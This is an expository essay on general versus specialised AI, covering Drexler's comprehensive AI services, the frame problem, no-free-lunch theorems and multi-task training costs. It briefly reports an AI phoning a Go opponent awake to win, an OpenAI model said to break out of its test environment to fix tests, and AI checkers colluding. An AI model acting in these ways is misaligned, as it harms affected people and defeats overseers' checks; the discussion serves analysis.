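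Yudkowsky describes general intelligence as the ability to learn to model many fields and to plan within and across them. DeepMind's earlier Go program, AlphaGo, could plan only in legal Go moves. A general system with the same goal might learn that its opponent was human, that humans need sleep, that a ringing phone wakes them, and that some internet services can make phone calls. It might then arrange a call to wake the opponent in the middle of the night.

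In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, Patel (2026) recalls defining intelligence as the ability to achieve one's goals in many domains. Somebody pointed out that this definition would make the world's most powerful politicians its most intelligent people. Yudkowsky's version is less vulnerable to this objection because it concerns what an agent can learn and plan, rather than how many people obey it.

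For Yudkowsky, generality is a kind of learning capacity, which a general system may well use to specialise. He suggests that an AI able to rewrite its own code could give itself algorithms designed for programming. People program with parts of the brain that evolved for life on the savannah, such as the visual cortex, and he thinks this is one reason they do it so badly. Such an AI would be very close to Lunt's specialisable intelligence, although Yudkowsky calls it general.

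How easily such a system could move between fields depends on what the fields have in common. Steering a ship and working at a forge both require a person to control movements and correct errors in real time, which scientists associate with a single part of the brain, the cerebellum. An ancient Greek would have seen little resemblance between the two. Yudkowsky infers that people probably underestimate how much different fields share, though he admits that arguments about people's psychology can't replace evidence about the fields themselves. He also recognises that an AI that can drive blue cars can almost certainly drive red ones, whereas a program can play superhuman Go without being able to do anything else. Most of the interesting cases lie between these extremes.

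The midnight phone call is an argument for some breadth in advance. A system that had studied only Go wouldn't think of the call, and nothing on the board would prompt it to learn about sleep or telephones.

### How a learner could know what is relevant

Selective learning looks circular, because judging whether a pattern is relevant to a task requires facts about the task that a learner new to the field doesn't yet have. If it discards whatever seems irrelevant, it relies on expertise it hasn't yet acquired. Lunt raises a similar difficulty for developers who hope to prepare a perfect dataset, but it applies equally to a learner that filters its own data.

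This difficulty is closely related to what philosophers call the frame problem, which began as a technical nuisance in AI. *Frame Problem* (Lormand, 1998) traces it to the situation calculus, a logical system for representing a changing world. A programmer gives the system axioms about change, such as that pressing a switch changes whether a lamp is lit, and that selling the lamp changes who owns it. These axioms don't imply that the lamp keeps its owner when somebody presses the switch, so the programmer has to state that as well. With 100 kinds of action and 1,000 kinds of fact, this could require nearly 100,000 statements, almost all of them saying that a kind of action leaves a kind of fact unchanged.

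Logicians have more or less solved the technical version of the frame problem, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem*. The philosophical version is how people decide based on what is relevant "without having explicitly to consider all that is not relevant". Chow (2013) describes it as how a thinking system limits the information it considers.

Conscious Entities' *Global workspace beats frame problem* (2010) summarises Daniel Dennett's illustration of the problem, which involves three robots. The first has to rescue a trolley from a room with a bomb in it, but the bomb is on the trolley, and the robot wheels both out. The second tries to work out everything that would follow from moving the trolley, and is still working when the bomb goes off. The third is designed to ignore irrelevant implications, and the bomb goes off while it is identifying them. Jerry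 Fodor argued more generally in *The Modularity of Mind* that anything a person already believes might bear on a new question, so nobody can safely decide in advance which beliefs are relevant.

A learner that checks every pattern for relevance would repeat the third robot's mistake. It has to detect a pattern before it can decide that the pattern is worthless, and by then it has done much of the work of learning it. It can still save capacity by forgetting the pattern afterwards. The circularity objection is therefore stronger against the idea that selective learning will save computing power than against the idea that it will save capacity.

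The robot example is at least as much of a problem for people who favour breadth. The second and third robots fail because they can't pick out what matters from everything they can infer, and a system that has read everything has far more to sort through. Language models avoid this problem because they don't go through a list. A model that reads about a bomb on a trolley uses a fixed amount of computation on each token, and training has already adjusted its weights so that the word "bomb" strongly affects what comes next. The model learned relevance as another pattern in the text, from writers who mentioned bombs when they mattered. This will sometimes fail, but so does human judgement. Chow argues that people don't solve the philosophical frame problem either, and only avoid some of the worries it raises.

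Murray Shanahan and Bernard Baars explained how a brain could avoid the search. On their account, many specialised processes run in parallel and compete to broadcast their findings to all the others, so no central process has to examine everything. This may explain how an experienced doctor notices the one important detail in a patient's history, but the doctor already has specialised processes that a beginner still has to acquire.

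### Starting from drives or rewards

A learner may not need to know what is relevant if it gets feedback on how well it is doing. A newborn doesn't know that milk is nutritious. It gets hungry, and the relief of feeding reinforces whatever it did beforehand and whatever cues it noticed. Those cues attract its attention the next time. Hunger starts the process, and each round of learning makes the baby better at picking out what is relevant in the next.

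This also works in machines. AlphaGo Zero was given the rules of Go but no human games. It started with random moves and learned which board patterns mattered by playing against itself. Goldfeder and colleagues point to self-play and evolutionary search as ways for AI systems to surpass people without imitating them. The circularity objection therefore doesn't prove that selective learning can't get started.

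The case for learning broadly first still has some force as an argument about efficiency. When a Go program plays itself, one side wins however badly both play, so the program can learn from its first game onwards. Most tasks don't provide such a signal. Suppose a task requires 20 correct choices in a row, with ten options each time. A learner that guesses at random, and is told only whether the whole sequence was right, will need about 10²⁰ attempts on average. If it gets feedback after every choice, it will need at most 200. If it gets no extra feedback but already knows enough to rule out eight of the ten options each time, it will need about a million on average. Broad knowledge can partly make up for a sparse reward, which helps explain why developers pretrain a language model before they apply reinforcement learning.

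Drives also contain a kind of prior knowledge. A baby that likes sweet things has in effect inherited information, built up over a very long period of evolution, that sweet things nourished its ancestors. Similarly, a hospital that rewards correct diagnoses has to find out which diagnoses were correct.

Lunt's example of a seven-year-old who learns from an addition problem but ignores calculus suggests a filter that requires less knowledge. She probably ignores calculus because it makes no sense to her, not because she has judged it unimportant, and she may well need it in ten years. A learner could likewise concentrate on whatever it was currently improving at, without knowing what was relevant. But useless details, such as the grain of a wooden floor, can also be learned, so this filter would be better at putting lessons in a sensible order than at excluding the useless ones.

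A system that learns from a reward picks out only what has affected the reward so far. If a hospital rewards an AI radiologist for finding tumours, the system may learn to ignore signs of thinning bones. A selective learner can correct a mistake about relevance later if someone has kept the data. If the hospital becomes interested in bones, the system can go back and study the old scans.

A selective learner does need a reason to go back. If it had never heard of osteoporosis, it would have to wait for somebody to tell it that a chest scan can reveal the condition. But one sentence in a textbook would be enough to raise the possibility, whereas learning to diagnose osteoporosis might take thousands of scans. A selective learner may therefore need very broad knowledge in advance, but that knowledge can be shallow.

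## The case for building specialists to order

Eric Drexler argues that a development process can produce a specialist for each task, so no single system has to know everything or judge what is worth learning. He sees nothing wrong, for example, with a radiology system that depends on people to tell it about osteoporosis. People run the development process now, and AI systems could gradually take over most of the work.

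### From an empty learner to a team of specialists

Drexler's *MDL Intelligence Distillation* (2015) presented an early version of the idea as an emergency measure. He supposed that AI systems could already write better AI systems, that nobody understood what was inside them, and that people would use them anyway because the rewards were large. He wanted to get superintelligent work out of this technology without letting any one system learn enough about the world to make plans for it.

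The first step is to separate the ability to learn from everything the system has learned. "MDL" stands for minimum description length, the length of the shortest description from which somebody could rebuild a system. An AI that improves other AIs needs a system to work on, some test tasks and a measure of improvement. Usually the measure would be how smart the new system is. Drexler replaces it with how small the system is:

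Improve(initial AI, initial AI, shortest description that still passes the tests) → distilled AI

The tests measure performance after the system has studied a suitable curriculum, so the process can discard anything a student could learn later. That includes most of biology and chemistry, as well as vocabulary, which takes up a lot of space and is easy to teach. The distilled system can't recover vocabulary by reasoning alone, since logic doesn't determine whether the people it meets speak English or Chinese. Something like mathematics, logic and statistics remains, perhaps only implicitly. Drexler compares the result to an infant, who knows no words but has strong built-in expectations about how languages work, and who may grow up to be a professor.

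Developers then give the distilled learner general lessons in how to learn, copy it, and teach each copy one field. They control what each copy reads, so one might study the structure, heat flow and aerodynamics of hypersonic aircraft but nothing about language or politics. Developers can distil this specialist again to remove whatever its job doesn't require, including the ability to learn. They can also restart it from a saved copy before each job, so it carries nothing over from the last.

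Finally, developers combine the specialists. In Drexler's engineering example, a customer talks to a "chat-and-sketch bot" that understands ordinary language and drawings. A second specialist turns the customer's wishes into a physical specification. Others propose designs and test them in simulation, and another explains the results. A curator stores the best new designs in a catalogue for later jobs, so the team gets better at engineering even if none of its members changes.

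If this worked, a superintelligent learner could start out knowing almost nothing. But the process begins with an AI already good enough to rewrite other AIs. Drexler's diagram labels it "Fat AI" and shows it taking in unrestricted knowledge. If that system became capable by reading everything, breadth came first, and the developers removed it afterwards. Drexler also leaves open how to measure description length in practice. A description that can call on a library of ready-made algorithms may be very short and still contain a great deal.

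### General intelligence as a service

Drexler's argument in *Reframing Superintelligence*, the 2019 report that followed his EA Global talk, no longer depends on an emergency. He says AI developers already build specialists, and argues that this practice could extend all the way to superintelligence. He calls the result comprehensive AI services (CAIS), where a service is any task a system performs for a client.

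The argument builds on his complaint that definitions of superintelligence conflate learning with competence. An expert who took a drug that blocked new long-term memories could still solve difficult problems, and people would still recognise the expert's intelligence. Developers also separate learning from competence whenever they release a model with fixed weights.

The system that reads the scans therefore doesn't have to be the one that learns. Drexler thinks a central development process will usually learn better, because it can pool experience. If *N* self-driving cars share their records, they gather a given amount of experience in 1/*N* of the time and the training cost per car also falls to 1/*N*, so a car that learned only from its own journeys couldn't compete.

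On this view, general intelligence belongs to the development process. If that process can supply a system for any task on request, customers get what they wanted from a general agent without anyone building one. Drexler pictures tasks as points in a space, with similar tasks close together, and services as tiles that each cover part of it. Software would represent a request as a long list of numbers and look for services with similar numbers. Alibaba had already shown that this kind of search was practical by using it to recommend products at a scale of billions of items and customers.

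When no existing specialist covers a request, a second layer of services trains a new one, perhaps by adapting a specialist in a similar task. A third layer, AI research itself, can look for new architectures and training methods, but this takes longer and costs more. Only the first customer with a particular unusual request has to wait for the data and the training.

Drexler argues that AI can do the work of the third layer because, if it can eventually automate any human task, it can automate the tasks that make up AI research. He sees no need for one system to do all of them, because designing chips, writing benchmarks and searching for better architectures are loosely connected jobs. The argument is plausible, but it doesn't establish how long a hospital would wait for a system built "on request". An AI radiologist might be ready in an afternoon, or only after somebody had spent two years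 collecting scans of a rare disease.

By 2019 Drexler had also relaxed his limits on what a specialist may know. A good translator has to understand sport, chemistry and human motives, even though it only translates text. Google researchers had trained a single network on 12 language pairs, with no more parameters than a network for one pair, and it came "reasonably close" to the best single-pair systems. Drexler's specialists can therefore have a narrow job and very broad knowledge. He points out that a system trained only on roads will rarely see a child chasing a ball, which is common in playgrounds. People who favour broad pretraining make much the same argument for learning from material outside the job.

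### Who decides what matters

Taylor Lunt wants selection to happen inside the learner, but in Drexler's scheme developers do it from outside. They choose the task, training data, performance measure and tests, and revise them when a released system makes mistakes. Nobody has to define good translation, for example, because these choices imply a definition. Drexler expects AI to take over the technical work while people continue to describe tasks and judge results. People can do this without slowing the research because they don't have to take part in each step. A model trained to predict human approval could settle routine questions, and refer a question to a person when it predicts that people will care about the answer but can't predict what they would want.

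Drexler's developers face much the same circular problem as a learner that filters its own data, but they can get around some of it by trial and error. They can train ten radiology systems on different data, test them all on the same patients, and keep the best, without knowing beforehand which data would help. They still need a test that counts a missed case of osteoporosis as a failure. Writing a good test is much easier than choosing every item in a training set, but testing is little help in a job where good and bad work look the same for years.

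### Armstrong's doubt about generalists

In *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence* (2014), Stuart Armstrong, another researcher associated with FHI, questioned the natural assumption that a sufficiently general intelligence could enter any field and outdo the specialists there. He doubted that building a general intelligence and letting it specialise was one of the best ways to reach a goal in a particular field. Programs had won at chess and the quiz show *Jeopardy!* without being good at anything else, while decades of work on general systems had produced very little.

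Armstrong illustrated the doubt with a toy model. He scored an AI from 0 to 100 on social, spatial and scientific intelligence, and multiplied the three scores to get its overall power. Systems scoring (10, 10, 10), (20, 20, 5) and (100, 5, 5) would have powers of 1,000, 2,000 and 2,500. If all three took the same effort to build, the most lopsided would be the best choice, even though multiplying the scores favours balance.

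The model is just as troubling for Drexler. A social specialist at (100, 5, 5) and a spatial one at (5, 100, 5) would score (100, 100, 5) if they worked together perfectly, for a power of 50,000. Armstrong imagined that they might instead combine so badly that they scored only (21, 21, 5), for a power of 2,205, which is less than the 2,500 each had alone. He made the numbers up, but they show how much depends on the connections between specialists.

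Armstrong recognised that somebody might avoid the problem by building a system very good at writing specialised programs, which is close to what Drexler later proposed. But Armstrong suspected that such a system would need a general understanding of problems. A commenter suggested a more modest "skill acquisition module" that would not be generally intelligent but could produce other modules that were good at particular things.

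Another commenter, the computer engineer Wei Dai, thought human history counted against Armstrong. People have specialised in hundreds or thousands of fields, such as chemical engineering, before evolution could produce a dedicated intelligence for any of them. Armstrong replied that a little understanding and planning can evidently achieve a lot, and that society took a very long time to develop its present abilities. This explained how modest generalists could succeed, but Armstrong was also conceding that they did. His evidence from AI is also weaker now, since a single language model can write software, translate and answer medical questions. Armstrong never doubted that general intelligence was possible.

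### Whether tools turn into agents

Another objection is that people won't be content with services that only give advice. Google Maps is a tool in this sense because it suggests routes and the driver decides. An agent chooses actions and carries them out. The writer Gwern Branwen argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that agents will beat tools commercially and intellectually.

The commercial argument is mostly about speed. If a person accounts for a fraction *h* of the time a process takes, speeding up everything else can make the process at most 1/*h* times faster. For example, if a human causes half the delay in a trading system, speeding up the rest can at most double the system's speed. People can also become a source of errors. In chess tournaments that allowed humans to play with computer help, the humans at first improved on the programs' choices, but from around 2007 human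 mistakes, including misclicks, increasingly decided games.

The intellectual argument is that a system learns and reasons better if it controls how it does so. It can decide which data to study, how long to work on a problem and what experiment to run next. A medical trial that stops once the answer is clear, for example, often needs far fewer patients than one of fixed size. Gwern adds a simple proof that the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool, assuming the agent has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help, because an agent can always behave like a tool by only answering questions.

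None of this shows that the agent has to be general. A radiology system that decides to take a second look at one corner of a scan is an agent in Gwern's sense, but it still only reads scans. Drexler's services include agents too, such as self-driving cars. He sees no need for a single agent that does everything and rebuilds itself as it works.

Gwern's argument does challenge the separation between a specialist and the process that develops it. Gwern wants an agent to control the choice of data, the training and the design of the network, all of which Drexler gives to developers. Drexler answers that developers can pool data from many copies and test each new version before releasing it. This is convincing for cars, which all do roughly the same job, but less so for a one-off scientific project, where most of the useful data comes from the project itself.

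*Tools want to become agents* gives another reason why the boundary might not hold. If someone asks a planning tool how best to use their resources, the tool is itself an unusually capable resource, so the best plan may be to use it as an agent. Even if the customer rejects that plan, a competitor may adopt it. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, on the website for the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, points out that companies already build agents because customers want them. It also argues that training for effectiveness tends to make systems more driven, and cites an OpenAI model, o1, that broke out of its test environment to fix broken tests. Drexler accepts that somebody will probably build general agents unless others prevent it, but doubts that they would offer much that a good set of services couldn't.

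### Whether one integrated agent would do better

An integrated agent might do better work because it can connect facts that nobody thought to pass between specialists. Suppose one service reads a hospital's scans and another reads its patient records. The records show that a patient has taken steroids for years, which can thin the bones, but nobody has asked for the scans to be checked for thinning. A system that had access to both might make the connection. Drexler's engineering specialists do exchange proposals and results, but one of them still has to request the right information.

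Drexler replies that an integrated agent would need the same internal divisions. Most of what an organic chemist knows doesn't depend on what a financial manager knows, so he sees little to gain from merging their work, and thinks that putting both in one system only makes the organisation harder to see. He cites a translation network that sends each fragment of a sentence to a few "experts" chosen from thousands of small networks. The experts specialised during training without anyone assigning them roles. But engineers trained them together as parts of one system, so the example supports specialisation much better than it supports developing specialists separately.

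He also argues that a general agent couldn't offer anything beyond CAIS, because CAIS includes the service of coordinating all the other services, and even the service of building general agents. This is true by definition, so it doesn't help a hospital choose between a specialist and a generalist system for radiology. The hospital would need to know how well each performs there.

### Teams made from one model

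OpenAI published its first paper on GPT-2, an early large language model, a month after Drexler's 2019 report. Developers now often build a team of agents by running several copies of one general model with different instructions and tools. One copy might divide up a project, several others might write the code, and another might check it.

Much as Drexler expected, each copy has a limited job, and its weights usually stay fixed while it works. Development also matches his account of how developers select what a system learns. For each of the practice environments that Patel described, somebody chooses the job, sets the exercises and decides what counts as success.

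The difference is that the copy that plans the project knows as much chemistry as the copy that does the chemistry, because they share the same weights. Creating a new specialist may take only a paragraph of instructions, because the developers have already trained the model broadly. Drexler has since conceded that language models significantly, though not decisively, weaken his argument against putting many abilities in one system. He now says that generality makes specialisation easier, which is very close to the case for learning broadly first.

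Using copies also loses some of the protection Drexler wanted from a team. He proposed that systems with different knowledge and training should check one another's work, and listed similarity and a shared history among the conditions that make it easier for AI systems to collude. Copies of one model are about as similar as two systems can be. Developers can give the checker different instructions, fine-tune it separately or use another company's model. Changing the instructions is easiest, but a checker that differs only in its instructions will probably miss a mistake that every copy learned in pretraining.

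## Whether breadth costs performance in each field

A team made from copies of one model works only if the model is good enough at every job on the team. If learning chemistry made the model slightly worse at programming, developers might do better to train a separate specialist for each job, as Drexler first proposed. *Minimizing Loss ≠ Maximizing Intelligence* and Goldfeder and colleagues both argue that breadth does reduce performance in this way, and both rely partly on the no free lunch theorems, a family of mathematical results from the 1990s.

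### What the theorems prove

The theorem about learning comes from the computer scientist David Wolpert (1996), in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*. He compared algorithms by their errors on cases absent from the training data. He found that, loosely speaking, for any two algorithms A and B, "as many" possible truths favour A as favour B.

In *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, Wolpert and Macready (1997) proved a similar result for search, where the aim is to find the best option, such as the most effective mixture of drugs, while trying as few as possible. Averaged over all possible problems, every search method does equally well, whether it moves towards better options, moves towards worse ones, or picks at random.

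Both results depend on giving every conceivable problem the same weight in the average. To see why, suppose a hospital has three scans, each of which either shows a tumour or doesn't. There are 2³ = 8 possible sets of correct answers, each of which is a function from scans to yes or no. A learner sees the answers for the first two scans and has to guess the third. One sensible rule is to guess the same answer again if the first two agree, and yes if they differ.

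| Correct answers | Guess for the third scan | Result |
|---|---|---|
| yes, yes, yes | yes | right |
| yes, yes, no | yes | wrong |
| yes, no, yes | yes | right |
| yes, no, no | yes | wrong |
| no, yes, yes | yes | right |
| no, yes, no | yes | wrong |
| no, no, yes | no | wrong |
| no, no, no | no | right |

The rule is right four times out of eight, and so is every other rule. Whatever the first two answers are, exactly two functions fit them, and those two give different answers for the third scan, so any guess is right for only one of them.

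Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, work through a similar case in which somebody predicts, on each of three mornings, whether the oatmeal will be tasty. There are 128 possible prediction rules and eight possible histories. Every rule makes no mistakes in one history, one mistake in three histories, two mistakes in another three, and three mistakes in the last. Averaged over the eight histories, a rule that expects good breakfasts to continue is therefore no more accurate than one that expects them to stop.

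Sterkenburg and Grünwald repeat a criticism from the 1990s that this way of averaging amounts to assuming that nobody can learn anything. If all eight functions are equally likely, the answers for two scans give no information about the third, just as two coin tosses give none about the next.

### What changes when simple functions count for more

Now suppose that each of the two functions whose answer never changes is four times as likely as any of the other six. The total weight is 2 × 4 + 6 × 1 = 14. The sensible rule predicts correctly for both of those functions and two of the other six, so it scores (4 + 4 + 1 + 1)/14, or about 71%. A contrary rule, which predicts a change after two matching answers but is otherwise the same, scores (1 + 1 + 1 + 1)/14, or about 29%.

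The sensible rule gains because the weights now connect what the learner has seen with what it hasn't. Unequal weights don't help without that connection. If functions that begin with yes were nine times as likely as the rest, the learner could predict the first scan quite well, but it would still have only an even chance of predicting the third. For search, Igel and Toussaint show in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization* that when the functions in a set are equally likely, all methods tie exactly when the set is closed under permutation, meaning that any reshuffling of a function's values among its inputs produces another function in the set. They think the problems people face in practice are unlikely to meet this condition. A set of mountains doesn't meet it, for example, because shuffling the heights on a map of a mountain wouldn't produce another mountain.

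Wolpert never maintained that the world weights all problems equally. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, treats equal weighting as a tool for proving other results, and Wolpert and Macready had already written that no practitioner faces such a mixture of problems. His point is that unequal weights don't by themselves favour any particular algorithm. If P(*f*) is the probability of meeting problem *f*, then

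average score of A = Σ P(*f*) × (score of A on *f*)

with the sum taken over all problems. An algorithm therefore does well only if its strengths match the problems that come up. If a prankster had arranged the scans so that a different answer usually followed two matching ones, the contrary rule would win.

Wolpert applies this even to cross-validation, the standard practice of holding back some of the data and choosing whichever algorithm predicts it best. Averaged over all problems, choosing the algorithm that predicts it worst would work equally well. He finds it hard to imagine a scientist doing that, but he thinks the preference for the best predictor rests on an assumption about the world that nobody has formalised. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that Wolpert hasn't justified weighting all problems equally either. They accept the weaker result that, for any algorithm working from data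 alone, there is some situation in which it does badly and another algorithm does well. This shows that no learner is best everywhere, but not how much of the real world one learner can cover.

### A definition of intelligence that favours simple environments

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter built a weighting like the one for the scans into a definition of intelligence. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), they define the universal intelligence of an agent π as

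Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

The sum runs over every computable environment μ, which is anything the agent can act in and receive rewards from, such as a game or a job. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect there, which is at most 1. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves the weight, so the four-to-one weighting of the scans corresponds to a two-bit difference.

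Legg and Hutter need unequal weights in any case, because weight can't be spread evenly over infinitely many environments. They give simpler environments more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. For example, most people continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although the formula 2*k*⁴ − 20*k*³ + 70*k*² − 98*k* + 48 also produces the first four numbers and gives 58 next. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the attempt to relate intelligence to decisions in a wide range of environments but rejects Occam's razor as a reason for the weights.

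Goldfeder and colleagues call Legg and Hutter's definition infeasible because no finite system could be strong in every computable environment. But the definition gives each environment a weight, and the weights add up to no more than 1, so some finite set of environments holds all but 0.01 of the total weight. An agent that ignored every other environment would lose at most 0.01 from its score. The infinite number of environments is therefore not the obstacle, though the finite set could still be far too large for any real system.

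The formula rewards flexibility. Legg and Hutter observe that if somebody changed the rules of chess, Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable player, while IBM's Deep Blue would be useless until its engineers had reworked it. But the formula's score would be a poor guide for a hospital. If the shortest description of a radiologist's job is a million bits long, the job has a weight of 2^(−1,000,000), and an agent could be hopeless at it with practically no effect on its score. Legg and Hutter also acknowledge that nobody can compute K exactly.

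Favouring simple problems also guarantees little on its own. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, prove that some algorithm beats guessing when simple problems are favoured, but call this result "extremely weak". Everitt, Lattimore and Hutter (2016), in *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution*, find an advantage in search too, but show that under weak assumptions no algorithm a computer could run does much better than random. This is because a problem can be easy to describe but very hard to search. For example, if one box in a million contains a prize, the box's number takes only six digits to write down, but opening an empty box gives no clue about which of the remaining boxes holds the prize.

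Lattimore and Hutter also show that a learner that prefers simple rules can go wrong when its data is narrow. Suppose each of the 16 strings from 0000 to 1111 is correctly labelled with its first digit. If a learner is given only the first eight labels, which are all 0, the simplest rule that fits is "always 0", and that rule is wrong for all of the other eight. If the learner had been given labels from across the list, it would very probably have found the right rule. A hospital that trained its system only on scans of young patients would run the same risk. This is a reason to train a radiology system on varied scans, but it doesn't follow that the system should be trained on law as well.

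### Whether real problems share enough structure

Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) argue in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* that real data are strongly biased towards simplicity and that neural networks share this bias. If so, one kind of learner can suit many fields.

Goldblum and colleagues base their evidence about data on compression. A network that predicts labels better than chance can be used to store them in less space, because extra information is needed only where its predictions are poor. Random labels don't compress, because there is no pattern to predict. They trained networks on a range of real datasets and, for most of the datasets, compressed the labels well below the size that random labels would need, even after counting the size of the network.

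Goldblum and colleagues then gave convolutional networks problems that plainly didn't suit their design. These networks are made for images, and their structure assumes that neighbouring pixels are related. The researchers took tables of data on subjects such as advertising clicks and airline delays, and turned each row into a small picture with one pixel per column, although neighbouring columns in such a table needn't be related. The networks still made good predictions, and the mathematical bound on their errors, which depends on how simple the learned solution is, accounted for most of their success.

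Language models showed the same bias towards simplicity. Goldblum and colleagues generated number sequences from short formulas, such as (2 + *i*) × *i*, which gives 0, 3, 8, 15. The probability that GPT-3, an early large language model, assigned to a sequence fell exponentially as its formula got more complex, and the bias was stronger in larger versions of GPT-3. Untrained GPT-2 networks, with random weights, were also biased towards repetitive sequences. The bias therefore comes partly from the design of the network, and training on text strengthens it.

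Goldblum and colleagues found that one learner could also cover datasets of very different sizes. A small image network called GoogLeNet did better on small datasets, and a larger vision transformer did better on a large dataset. They combined the two, with a penalty for relying on the larger network unless the data justified it. The combination had the advantages of both networks, so nobody had to choose between them by hand.

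These results suggest that the no free lunch theorems have little bearing on the problems people want to solve. Goldblum and colleagues conclude that the theorems "should play no part" in discussions of how to design models. They don't claim that one design has no limits. Transformers, for example, the type of network behind most language models, use a bounded amount of computation on each input and fail at some simple problems with a recursive structure.

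Most of the experiments, however, test ways of learning rather than what one trained system can retain. A network that predicted airline delays, for example, was trained only on airline delays. The finding that a single design can learn many fields, one at a time, supports both Lunt's specialisable system and a general one. It doesn't establish that one network can learn all the fields together without getting worse at some of them.

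### What the critics of breadth can infer

Lunt takes the theorem to mean that any AI model that improves on one class of problems gets worse on others, so a general system with a fixed amount of computing power must lose some performance to breadth, but these losses can fall entirely on problems that nobody has. The sensible rule for reading scans succeeds on yes-yes-yes and no-no-no, and this is offset by its failures on yes-yes-no and no-no-yes. A learner could likewise get better at both radiology and law while getting worse at predicting random labels.

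The problems people care about may make up only a tiny part of all possible distributions of data, and a single system could do well on all of them. A figure in the textbook-style survey *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008) may explain why Lunt's inference is still tempting. It plots the performance of several classifiers over all possible distributions. The general-purpose classifier does moderately well everywhere, and the area under the curve is the same for every classifier, which makes it look as though a system must be either mediocre at everything or excellent at something.

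Goldfeder and colleagues are more convincing when they use the theorems against definitions of AGI that cover anything computable. If all those tasks mattered equally, no system could be good at them all. They are also right that an algorithm does well by fitting its target. But they also say that the theorems, along with evidence of interference between tasks, give reason to expect that an AI that folds both proteins and laundry will be worse at folding proteins than a specialist. These are just two tasks, each with a great deal of structure, so it takes experiments to find out whether learning one makes a system worse at the other.

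Their other general arguments have similar gaps. They cite biologists who find that a generalist organism has traits suited to several environments but never the ideal combination for any of them. An animal has only one body, though, whereas software can use different weights for different tasks. They also point out that many classes of planning problem are intractable in the worst case, and that a specialised agent can avoid the worst cases by restricting what it deals with. A general agent can avoid them too, if nobody needs them solved.

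They accept the computer scientist Rich Sutton's "bitter lesson" that methods which make good use of more computing power tend to beat those built on human knowledge of a field. They expect developers to need less and less knowledge of proteins to build a protein-folding system, but think the system will still benefit from concentrating on proteins. That may well be true, but it depends on how much of the effort a system puts into other fields is also useful for proteins.

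### What ten related fields would cost

Goldfeder and colleagues assume that each task requires separate effort when they argue that the effort for each task falls to zero. Elsewhere in the same paper, they acknowledge that learning several tasks can improve performance when the tasks share an underlying structure. A simple model shows how much difference this could make.

Suppose it takes 100 units of training effort to reach expert level in any one of ten fields. Of these, 80 cover what all ten fields need, perhaps including language, code and logic, and 20 cover what is particular to the field. Training ten separate systems takes 10 × (80 + 20) = 1,000 units. One system that learns all ten fields needs the shared training only once, so it takes 80 + 10 × 20 = 280 units.

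For *n* fields with a shared cost *s* and a particular cost *p*, the totals are:

separately: *n*(*s* + *p*)

together: *s* + *np*

In the combined system, each field needs an average of *s*/*n* + *p* units. With these numbers, the average falls from 100 for one field to 28 for ten, and approaches 20 as more are added. It never falls below 20, so Goldfeder and colleagues are right about the limit. A fixed budget divided among more and more tasks will eventually leave less than 20 units for each. But sharing makes the limit much higher. A budget of 1,000 units is enough for 10 fields separately or 46 together.

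Lunt's argument about fixed computing power is also partly right. A hospital that wants only a radiologist needs 100 units, not 280. If it had 280, it could put the extra 180 into radiology and might get a better radiologist than the general system. How much better depends on how much the additional training still helps. But if a developer with customers in all ten fields divided 280 units among ten separate systems, each would get only 28, less than the 80 needed for the shared material.

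The numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real proportions. If only 5 units in every 100 were shared, learning ten fields together would take 955 units instead of 1,000, and the saving might not justify coordinating the work.

### When fields interfere with each other

The model leaves out negative transfer, in which learning one field makes a system worse at another. Goldfeder and colleagues mention two causes. Tasks may compete for a network's limited capacity, or they may pull its weights in conflicting directions during training.

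A network with one weight, *w*, can illustrate the second cause. Suppose its error in field A is (*w* − 1)² and its error in field B is (*w* + 1)². Training on A alone would set *w* to 1, and training on B alone would set it to −1, with no error in either case. If the network trains equally on both, the total error is 2*w*² + 2, which is lowest when *w* is 0. Each field is then left with an error of 1, and further training can't reduce one without increasing the other. A second weight would solve the problem if the network could tell which field it was working in.

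Interference of this kind could cancel the savings from shared material. Suppose that every pair of fields adds *c* units to the cost of learning them together. Ten fields make 45 pairs, so the combined system costs 280 + 45*c*. At 16 units per pair, that comes to 1,000, the same as ten separate systems, and anything higher makes separation cheaper. For *n* fields, with the same 80 shared units as before, the saving from learning them together is

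(*n* − 1) × (80 − *cn*/2)

With only one unit of interference per pair, the combined system still needs fewer resources for up to 160 fields. Beyond that it needs more, because the number of pairs grows much faster than the number of fields.

Interference is unlikely to be so uniform in practice. Radiology might interfere with a few fields that use the same words or images differently, and hardly at all with contract law. A larger network would also have more capacity to learn fields that interfere with each other. A developer who found two such fields could train them separately and keep everything else together, so a few bad combinations wouldn't justify a separate system for every job.

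### Specialists inside a single model

Some networks do this kind of separation internally. In an ordinary language model, every token passes through all the weights in each layer. A mixture-of-experts model replaces part of some layers with several smaller networks, called experts, and a router that chooses between them. Drexler cited a translation version of this design.

Say a layer has 64 experts. When a token arrives, the router calculates a score for each of them from the token's current representation, which reflects the surrounding text as well as the token itself. It picks the two highest scorers, and only those two process the token. The layer then adds up their results in proportion to their scores:

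output = *g*₁ × E₁(token) + *g*₂ × E₂(token)

Here E₁ and E₂ are the chosen experts, and *g*₁ and *g*₂ are their shares, which add up to 1. The router is trained along with the experts. If an expert does well with a certain kind of token, the router sends it more of them, and the expert gets more training on that kind. Designers usually have to limit the router's reliance on the few experts it selects most often early in training, because the others would otherwise learn very little.

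Routing can remove the conflict in the one-weight example. The router could send inputs from field A to an expert where *w* is 1 and inputs from field B to an expert where *w* is −1, leaving no error in either field. What the fields have in common can stay in the parts of the network that every token uses.

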